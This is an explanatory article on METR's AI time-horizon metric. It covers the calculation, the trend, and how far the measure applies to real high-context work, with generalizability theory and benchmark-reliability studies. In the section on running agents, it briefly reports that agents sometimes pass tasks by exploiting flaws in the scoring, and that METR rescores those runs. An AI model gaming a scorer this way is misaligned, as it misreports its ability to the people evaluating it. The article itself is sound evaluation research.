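# Do AI time horizons generalize to high-context real-world work?

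## What is an AI time horizon, and how is it calculated?

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do on its own, stated in human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a predicted 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper for METR, a non-profit research organization that tests AI models. METR has since published time horizons for more than thirty models. The figures have risen exponentially and now appear in forecasts of AI progress, in company strategy and in arguments over whether to slow AI development.

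Most of METR's tasks come from software work. Each has full instructions, and a program marks the answer. Much paid work has neither, and depends on what the worker learned months earlier about the project and the people on it. Researchers disagree about how far time horizons apply to such work, and the answer depends partly on how METR calculates them.

### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model alone only produces text. To let it work on a computer, engineers put a scaffold around it, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line, manages the record of what it has done, and carries out the actions it writes. The model and its scaffold together are called an agent. An agent reads the task, then repeatedly runs a command, reads the result, and chooses the next step until it submits an answer or reaches its limit on time or text.

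Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by how many a model completes successfully. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the time horizon paper, described what usually happens to a benchmark in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do badly at first, then improve until the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models fail so few tasks that the scores no longer separate them. Researchers then build a harder benchmark, but its percentages have no fixed relation to the old ones, so a score of 90% on a language quiz from 2018 can't be compared directly with a score of 30% on a programming test from 2025. The time people take to complete the tasks provides a common scale, because researchers can measure it on both tests.

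### The tasks

The first task suite, TH1, held 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks in TH1 | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps from a software developer's work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
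| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours each | Difficult engineering problems from machine learning research |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023, which fail at nearly all longer tasks. One of them, find_shell_script, is a multiple-choice question that takes a person about three seconds. The solver picks which of the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script. Near the other end of METR's range of task lengths, cuda_backtesting takes eight hours. The solver has to make a Python program that replays a trading strategy on past data run about thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip, while keeping all of the program's functions.

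Although the two tasks differ in length, both are self-contained, so the solver needs no knowledge of a project beyond what the task supplies. Both also specify clearly what counts as success, and a program scores them.

Rein gave several reasons for using mostly software tasks. METR worries most about dangers that depend on skill in programming, cybersecurity and AI research; AI developers put much of their effort into the same fields; and code is far easier to check automatically than a short story. He accepted the objection that horizons measured in the fields developers prioritize will overstate what models can do elsewhere.

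### Timing people

METR pays people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, which came from HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

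The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. Rein explains that completion times vary by multiples, so one very slow person would dominate an ordinary mean. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary means would raise the human times by only about 25%.

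Leaving out the failures is more debatable. If a skilled person gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than that, so counting such attempts would raise the human times. METR leaves them out because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and Rein added that using the failures well would require many more attempts per task.

Some tasks have no usable human completion time, so METR substitutes an expert's estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that METR did this for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, the revised suite of 228 tasks it introduced in January 2026 (METR, 2026). They put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

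### Running the agents

For each new model, METR picks a scaffold and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent several times on each task in the main set, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The original paper used about eight runs per task. METR's web page of running figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six. Staff also look for runs where the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them.

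METR counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a human-level threshold for success. The threshold for RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, and the threshold for HCAST is the target the human baseliners were trying to reach.

Many tasks belong to families of similar problems. To keep large families from dominating the result, the calculation also weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks then counts as much as three unrelated ones.

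### From success rates to a horizon

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. When Kwa and colleagues compared models' average success rate with the logarithm of human time, the straight-line fit accounted for about 80% of the variation. METR therefore fits a curve, separately for each agent, that turns human time into a probability of success. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, with simpler letters, it is

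logit p = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the agent's chance of success on it. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely. The number a sets the agent's general level of ability, and the slope b is the amount by which the logit falls each time t doubles. Logistic regression finds the a and b that best fit the agent's record of successes and failures.

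The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the logit is zero. Setting a − b log₂(t) = 0 gives log₂(t) = a/b, and so

50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

For any other probability q the same steps give 2^((a − logit q)/b).

For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, so each halving of task length raises its logit by 0.6. On a one-hour task its logit is 0.6, which is a 65% chance of success. On a four-hour task the logit is −0.6 and the chance is 35%, and at eight hours the chance is 23%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which is a logit of about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. Raising the logit from 0 at the 50% horizon to 1.39 takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of the task length, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

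So an agent with a "two-hour horizon" achieves even an 80% success rate only on tasks of less than half an hour. The slope in the example is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.7 and 0.54.

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so the 50% horizon and the slope together determine the 80% horizon. If an agent gets better at very long tasks and no worse at short ones, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not become worse at any task. For example, if the 50% horizon rises to 150 minutes while the slope drops to 0.5, the 80% horizon falls to 22 minutes. METR acknowledged this effect in its January note and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to support one. Nguyen and Fithian have since fitted such curves to METR's data.

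The formula also gives a 99% horizon, about 36 seconds for the agent in the example, but that figure is unreliable. METR estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no agent could reach 99%.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a person would need for the work, though people often take it to mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than a person, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go. An agent could also run all night on work that would take a person little time. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one at the same time. Its model of a long task is more like debugging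 a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out. The article described chief executives who had changed their companies' strategy because they believed AI might replace whole departments. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do a full day of anyone's job. METR's tasks cover a narrow set of fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

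A time horizon reflects a model's average performance over a collection of tasks, and tasks that take humans the same time can differ a good deal in how hard they are for the model. For example, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the rest. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily have an even chance of completing a particular two-hour job. It may always succeed or always fail at that job, and the horizon can't be used to predict which.

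This limits what a manager can conclude about delegation. The January note suggests that where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, a task may be worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the time horizon also does not double the amount of work a manager can delegate, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

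### The trend

To measure the rate of progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240). On their tasks, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes.

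The researchers trusted the trend line more than any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would lengthen every model's horizon by a similar factor and hardly change the doubling time. Extending the line, they projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They cautioned that this range leaves out most of the uncertainty, which comes from whether the trend will change and whether it holds for real work at all.

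METR's most recent figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They are based on a new task suite, TH2, in which most of the human times are estimates. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

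### A test task and a week at work

A working week of human time is quite different from a week of somebody's job, and a shorter task is enough to show why.

In munge_data, a 56-minute HCAST task, the solver gets a file of records in one format and some examples of records before and after conversion to another. The solver must work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. The examples contain all the rules. The files don't change while the solver works, no one else is involved, and a program checks whether the script is correct.

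An engineer who has worked on a company's billing system for two years might spend a week moving its customer records to a new format. Some of the rules she needs are written down, but she knows others only from experience. For example, the reporting team still uses a field that is documented as obsolete, and a large client has an exception that someone agreed to by phone. She spends Monday finding out whether the sales team needs the old records. On Wednesday, another team changes its plans, so she has to change hers. Her work gets no score at the end of the week. Instead, a colleague reads it and decides whether it fits the rest of the system, and if they both miss a mistake, customers will get a wrong invoice.

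High-context work is work whose speed or quality depends on knowledge of the project, its people and its history that the worker gained beforehand. METR acknowledges that its baseliners lack this knowledge of their tasks. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, rather than for someone who already knows the project. In one small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to do the same jobs.

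The engineer's week differs from the test in more than context. Kwa and colleagues note that realistic tasks are rarely scored automatically and often involve other people or agents, limited resources, changing surroundings and a need for high reliability. The writer Benjamin Todd puts first the task of working out what needs doing, which no baseliner has to do.

An agent that can sustain a month of work might pick up missing context as a new employee does. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their milestone partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and become useful at about that point. The argument is reasonable, but the task suites of 2025 and early 2026 could not test it. New employees learn a project largely by asking the people on it, and in January 2026 METR had no task in which an agent exchanged messages with a person. METR says in its note that the tasks do not settle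 whether a three-year horizon would mean an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with none.

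## What does it mean for a time horizon to generalize?

Anyone who says that an agent with a 40-hour horizon could do the billing engineer's week is assuming that a score from one set of conditions applies to another. Examiners face the same problem. A student writes three essays, and two markers read them and give a grade. A university uses that grade to judge how well the student writes in general, not just on those questions or for those markers.

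Generalizability theory, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, divides the error in a test score by source, so that a researcher can see which part of the test to improve. Older test theory treated a score as a true value plus a single error term. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the newer theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) reviews the next few years of work, and Brennan (2001) is a textbook with the same title.

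### Facets and the universe of generalization

In the essay example, the student is the object of measurement. A facet is any condition of the measurement that could have been different, such as the questions or the markers. Cronbach's group wrote, in a passage that Shavelson and Webb quote, that some conditions "could be altered without making the score any less acceptable". The universe of generalization is the full set of conditions that the user of a score wants it to apply to, and the student's universe score is their average score over all of those conditions. Nobody can observe that average, so the university uses the grade instead.

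The person using a score chooses the universe it should generalize to. Brennan's teaching module, also called *Generalizability Theory* (2025, first printed in 1992), gives the example of an investigator who would accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a marker. Someone interested in how high school teachers mark would learn little from her study, even if she carried it out perfectly.

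With time horizons, the object of measurement is normally the model, and the facets include the tasks, the scaffold, the scoring method and the people who supplied the human times. The universe depends on the claim. A narrow universe of more tasks like METR's is enough for the claim that a new model beats last year's at self-contained software tasks, but the claim that the model could do the engineer's week requires a universe that includes undocumented rules, colleagues who change their plans, and a reviewer in place of a scoring program.

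A study can estimate the effect of a condition only if it varies that condition. METR's tasks all come with full instructions, so its scores contain almost no information about the effect of missing context on AI performance, and more scores from the same kind of task would not add any.

### Estimating the sources of error

A generalizability study, or G-study, varies the facets and estimates how much each one contributes to the differences between scores. Its results are variance components. In Brennan's invented example, several markers score every student's answer to every essay question, and the investigator gets these estimates:

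| Source of variation | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 |
| Questions | 0.06 |
| Markers | 0.02 |
| Students × questions | 0.15 |
| Students × markers | 0.04 |
| Questions × markers | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The component for questions measures how much questions differ in difficulty for everybody. The students × questions interaction measures how much particular questions suit particular students, as a question about sailing suits a student who sails. At 0.15, the interaction is more than half as large as the variation between students, so a student's grade on a single essay depends heavily on which question came up.

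In a decision study, or D-study, the investigator uses these components to predict how well a different test would work. Averaging over more questions or markers shrinks every component that involves them. With three questions and two markers, the student-question interaction falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the student-marker interaction from 0.04 to 0.02, and the remainder from 0.12 to 0.02. Extra questions help more than extra markers in this example, and Brennan finds little benefit in using more than three markers.

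Which components count as error depends on what the score is for. If the questions are hard, every student's grade falls but their order stays the same. A university that admits the best hundred applicants still admits the same people, but one that admits everybody above a fixed grade turns away people it should have taken. Relative error is error in comparisons between students, so it includes only the remainder and the interactions that involve students. It is 0.09 in Brennan's example. Absolute error also includes how hard the questions were and how strict the markers were, which brings it to 0.12.

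The generalizability coefficient is the variance of the universe scores divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error. Here it is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 1 would mean the test ranks students exactly by their universe scores. Using absolute error instead of relative error gives 0.68.

A study described by Shavelson and Webb shows how much one interaction can matter. Two interviewers questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters judged each survivor's anxiety from the interviews. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the variance from the interaction between survivors and interviewers was almost as large, at 1.82. The coefficient was 0.56, and with only two interviewers, even an unlimited number of raters could not have raised it above 0.67.

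Claims about time horizons can be relative, such as "GPT-5 has a longer horizon than o3", or absolute, such as "GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes". The absolute claim would be wrong if METR's tasks were unusually easy for their length. A doubling time is relative, since it depends on the differences between models released at different dates. That is why METR could trust its trend line more than any one model's horizon.

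### Ranking models over tasks and scaffolds

Agents add a facet that students don't have. A student takes an exam alone, but a model always works through a scaffold, and some models may suit a particular scaffold better than others do. The coefficient for ranking models is then

V_M / (V_M + V_IM/n_i + V_MA/n_a + V_res/(n_i n_a))

V_M is the variance between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds. V_IM is the interaction between models and tasks, as when some tasks are unusually hard for one model. V_MA is the interaction between models and scaffolds. V_res is the remaining variance, including random variation between runs. The test uses n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds. The variances are in squared logits because the underlying data are successes and failures.

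The formula does not include the overall difficulty of a task or the overall quality of a scaffold, because both raise or lower every model's results together, as long as every model takes the same test.

Suppose that V_M = 1, V_IM = 2, V_MA = 0.5 and V_res = 3.29. The first three numbers are invented. The last is π²/3, the variance of the random part of a pass-or-fail result in a logistic model. With fifty tasks and one scaffold the coefficient is

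1 / (1 + 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.066) = 0.62

Most of the error comes from using a single scaffold. V_IM is four times as large as V_MA, but the test averages V_IM over fifty tasks and V_MA over only one scaffold. Adding more tasks would shrink the 0.04 and 0.066 error terms toward zero but leave the 0.5 unchanged, so the coefficient could never exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67. Running the same fifty tasks in four scaffolds would raise it to 0.85.

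Using four scaffolds raises the number of runs per model from 50 to 200, but the extra scaffolds contribute more to that improvement than the extra runs do. Running 200 different tasks in one scaffold would give only 0.66, while running 13 tasks in each of four scaffolds would give about 0.75 with 52 runs, close to the original budget.

### Hardy and colleagues' study of agent benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated these components for real agents, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Of these runs, 29,923 came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results maintained by a group at Princeton University. The leaderboard covers 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The other 13 benchmarks came from the Harbor Index, a small set of difficult tasks, and the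 paper used them only to check its results on combining benchmarks.

They calculated two coefficients for each of the nine main benchmarks. One is for ranking fixed systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold. If a model does well because the scaffold suits it, this coefficient treats that advantage as part of the system's ability. The other is for ranking the underlying models, and it treats the same advantage as error. They also calculated how reliable the ranking of models would become with unlimited tasks of the same kind.

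| Benchmark | Kind of work | Fixed systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published scientific results | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis for science | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | Airline customer service | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing reported faults in real software | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
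| USACO | Competitive programming | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | Questions that need several tools | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | Long searches on the web | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Jobs on live websites | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The coefficients for fixed systems range from 0.94 to 0.99, so a company choosing the best finished product can rely on the rankings, at least for work like the benchmark. The coefficients for the underlying models range from 0.15 to 0.84. Even with unlimited tasks, these would rise by at most about 0.10, on τ-bench Airline, and by almost nothing on Online-Mind2Web.

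Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from nearly zero to 0.58. Switching scaffolds often changed which tasks an agent solved without changing its overall score much.

Spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using a single benchmark, raised the projected coefficient for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but the researchers calculated that about 14 tasks from each benchmark, costing roughly $8,100, would be enough for a coefficient of 0.71. Their combined estimates of model ability also matched the rankings on four outside benchmarks better than simple average scores did, but three of those comparisons involved only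 six or seven models.

Absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings, and on several benchmarks their coefficient stayed near zero however many tasks the researchers assumed. This matters for time horizons because they are absolute figures. METR's use of human completion times reduces the problem, but it can't correct for tasks that are harder for models than those times suggest, or for a scaffold that lowers every model's performance.

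The study's universe consists of tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds like those on the leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues say that results can generalize to new benchmark-like tasks without generalizing to real-world use. Even a coefficient of 0.99 would therefore not show that the agents could do the engineer's week of work.

### How much does the scaffold matter?

The low coefficients for models could mean that scaffolds matter a great deal, or that the models were too similar to tell apart. For comparison, *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified (500 reported faults in open-source software) and 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks).

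Across all the SWE-bench runs, models accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairs of model and scaffold for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of those models from the effects of their scaffolds. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, with a wide interval of 54% to 93%, while scaffolds accounted for 14% and pairs for 5%. On Terminal-Bench, where far more models and scaffolds overlap, models accounted for 91%, scaffolds for 5% and pairs for 4%.

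Bulut's variance components imply that the coefficient for ranking models could reach about 0.94 on the overlapping SWE-bench runs and 0.96 on Terminal-Bench, even with a single scaffold. Hardy and colleagues got 0.55 for their small version of SWE-bench, but only two of its 24 models ran in both scaffolds, so it provides very little evidence about how models and scaffolds interact.

The two studies disagree mainly because they chose different models. They found interactions of fairly similar size in logits, but the variance between models was about 0.6 in Hardy and colleagues' combined analysis, 2.4 on Terminal-Bench and 5.1 in Bulut's overlapping SWE-bench runs. Hardy and colleagues warn that testing closely matched models lowers the coefficient however good the benchmark is.

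METR's trend covers an even wider range. If each doubling of the horizon is worth about 0.7 logits, GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, is about 11 logits below a model with a horizon of one working week. No plausible choice of scaffold would change the order of those two models, but the scaffold could change the order of two models released in the same month. The typical effect of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold was 0.56 logits in Bulut's overlapping SWE-bench runs and 0.31 logits on Terminal-Bench as a whole. At the same slope, these effects would change a horizon by factors of about 1.7 and 1.4.

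Averages can hide these effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models the same safety tests directly and through three scaffolds, collecting 60,112 scored answers. The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But when one scaffold split each question into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 percentage points worse on a test of whether models flatter the user, and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

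Whether the scaffold should count as a source of error in a time horizon is also debatable. METR adjusts a scaffold for each model because it wants to know what the model can do with good tools. On that view, the universe contains only well-suited scaffolds, and an average that includes poor ones would understate the model's ability. But an employer may use whatever scaffold it has already bought. METR has compared models in its own two evaluation systems, but a company's scaffold could differ from both by more than they differ from each other.

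### Coefficients depend on the universe

The same ceiling appears when a language model judges the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 such judgements of 42 AI systems and found that, with one judge, extra questions soon stopped improving the ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the coefficient could not rise above 0.60 when the universe contained nine judges, including one chosen for being weak. With only the six current models as judges, the ceiling on the same answers rose to 0.80. Asking judges to compare two answers directly, instead of giving each a mark, raised it to 0.99.

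A reported coefficient or margin of error therefore means little unless the reader knows which conditions it covers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses simulations to show that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the right answer less often as a benchmark grows, if they leave out the effects of the judge and the wording of the prompt. Adding questions narrows the interval but doesn't reduce those effects. An interval that allows only for the choice of tasks within METR's suites would have the same weakness if someone applied it to a company's projects.

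Shavelson and Webb called variance components the theory's Achilles heel, because estimates from samples of ordinary size are unstable. The variance between the objects of measurement is among the hardest components to estimate well. In Gringras's study of six models and four benchmarks, the coefficient for an overall safety score was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The study's thousands of individual answers did little to narrow the interval, because they came from so few models and benchmarks.

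### A change in level and a change in trend

Forecasts depend on how long horizons are and how quickly they double, and we can infer little about either from a low coefficient. The derivation below uses METR's formula to show what happens to both on harder work. It does not come from any published study, and its numbers are invented.

In METR's formula, an agent's logit of success on a task that takes a person time t is a − b log₂(t). Suppose that some condition of real work, such as an incomplete set of instructions, lowers the logit by c. The 50% horizon becomes

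2^((a − c)/b) = 2^(a/b) / 2^(c/b)

so the condition divides the horizon by 2^(c/b). If c and b are the same for every model, every horizon shrinks by the same factor. On METR's logarithmic chart, the whole line moves down and keeps its slope. The level has changed but the doubling time hasn't.

Suppose the slope b is 0.7 and the ability of the best models, a, rises by 2.1 logits a year. The horizon then doubles 2.1/0.7 = 3 times a year, or every four months. A condition that lowers the log-odds of success by 1.4 divides every horizon by 2^(1.4/0.7) = 4. Two doublings take eight months, so horizons on the harder work are eight months behind those on the test.

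A drop of 1.4 logits is large enough to lower a success rate from 80% to 50%, so the 50% horizon on the harder work is about the same as the 80% horizon on the test. But progress is so fast that this drop shifts a forecast by only eight months.

The result is very different if the cost changes with the release date. Newer models might lose more than older ones because developers train them on tasks that resemble the tests, while their ability to work with missing information improves more slowly. If the cost rises by 0.7 logits a year, ability on the harder work rises by only 2.1 − 0.7 = 1.4 logits a year. The horizon doubles twice a year, or every six months. In general, if ability on the test rises by g logits a year and the cost by k, the doubling time in months is

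12b / (g − k)

Performance might also drop less for newer models than for older ones between the test and the harder work. In that case, k is negative and horizons grow faster on the harder work than on the test. The table starts with a four-hour horizon on the test and a drop of 1.4 logits on the harder work.

| | Test tasks | Harder work, fixed cost | Harder work, cost rising 0.7 a year | Harder work, cost falling 0.7 a year |
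|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| After one year | 32 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| After two years | 256 hours | 64 hours | 16 hours | 256 hours |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 3 months |

A researcher who tested only the models available at the start could not tell the three kinds of harder work apart, but the forecasts soon diverge. The horizon on the test reaches a working month (167 hours) after about 22 months. On the harder work, it takes about 30 months with the fixed penalty and 44 months with the rising one. The falling penalty reaches zero after two years, and by then the harder work is no harder for the models than the test.

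The doubling time can also change even if the penalty on each task is the same for old and new models. Suppose the condition has no effect on a one-minute task but lowers the log-odds of success by another 0.35 logits with each doubling of task length. The slope then rises from 0.7 to 1.05 logits per doubling. If ability still rises by 2.1 logits a year, the horizon doubles every six months instead of every four. Missing context might well work this way, since an unwritten rule is more likely to matter at some point in a long project. A fixed penalty therefore leaves the doubling time unchanged only if it is the same for short and long tasks as well as for old and new models.

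### Data that would tell them apart

To separate a change in level from a change in trend, researchers need results for models from several dates on both easier and harder versions of similar tasks. The best design would change one condition at a time. For example, models could do the same software task once with full instructions and once with a few missing, using the same scaffold and scoring method. The average gap in logits between the two versions is the change in level. If the gap grows or shrinks with the models' release dates, the trend has changed too. The tasks also need to vary in length to show whether the gap is larger on long ones.

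The gap has to be measured in logits because percentage points can mislead. A gap of 1.4 logits lowers a 50% success rate on the easier version to about 20%, a drop of 30 points. For a newer model that succeeds 98% of the time on the easier version, the same gap lowers the rate to about 92%, a drop of 6 points. Someone comparing the two models in percentage points would conclude that the newer one had nearly overcome the difficulty, even though the gap in logits had not changed.

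A rough calculation shows how much data this takes. With 100 independent tasks in each version and success rates near 50%, the standard error of each logit is about 0.2. The change in the gap from an old model to a new one depends on four of these logits, so its standard error is about 0.4. If the gap grows by 0.7 logits a year, the change would be clearly detectable after two years, when it reaches 1.4, but not after six months, when it is only 0.35. Using the same jobs in both versions would help, while tasks that nearly every model passes or fails would add little information.

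In generalizability theory, whether the instructions are complete is a facet. Its average effect across models changes the overall level of the time horizons. Its effect can also differ between models, which changes individual horizons, and if those differences follow release date, the trend changes too. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel, Zhang et al., 2026) analyzes benchmark scores of models of different sizes and estimates how much each facet changes the general level of the scores and the rate at which they vary with model size. A study of time horizons could adapt its statistical model by replacing model size with release date.

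None of these studies covers time horizons, which may not yet have had a full G-study. Researchers have addressed part of the problem by fitting item-response models, which give each task its own difficulty, to METR's data. METR's suites have enough tasks to study how the choice of tasks affects the results, and its records of human attempts allow some study of the timing. The data contain much less information about scaffolds, because METR normally picks one for each model, and almost none about context.

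## How much do the estimates depend on the tasks chosen and the people timed?

In January 2026 METR changed its tasks and reran 14 of its 33 models. The models were the same, so any change in their horizons had to come from the tasks, the evaluation software or chance. This makes the revision close to an experiment on the choice of tasks.

### The revision of January 2026

METR turned TH1 into TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removing 15 and altering 53. Most of the tasks it removed or altered had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or flaws that an agent could exploit. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, of which only about 100 were unchanged from TH1. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

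| Model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 moved outside its old confidence interval. But the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old horizons.

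The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval, which ran from 129 to 211. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of the old ones. METR attributes the change to the added tasks, which it says come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. In generalizability theory terms, TH1 and TH1.1 sample slightly different universes of tasks, and nobody has defined either one exactly.

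Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 changes a forecast noticeably but not hugely. A five-hour horizon needs about five more doublings to reach a working month. At the rates measured since 2023, that takes 27 months on TH1 and 22 months on TH1.1. At the TH1.1 rate since 2024, it takes 15 months, so the choice of starting year matters at least as much as the choice of suite.

### Vivaria and Inspect

In January, METR also switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of this switch from that of the new tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems.

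GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was longer in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria. The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 changed by 7% or less between the two systems. Success rates differed by a statistically significant amount only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. When METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, each model's horizons were nearly the same. For example, o3's was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

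The largest difference is a factor of about 1.5, close to what Bulut's estimates for particular pairs of model and scaffold would predict. Some of it is random variation between runs. The differences have no clear relation to release date, so they would add scatter around the trend line without changing its slope. METR concluded that the new software accounts for only a small share of the changes in the table.

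### What the confidence intervals cover

METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from each chosen family, and runs from each chosen task, in the same way. METR fits the success curve to the resampled runs, calculates a horizon from the curve, and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. METR samples whole families first because treating similar tasks as unrelated would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

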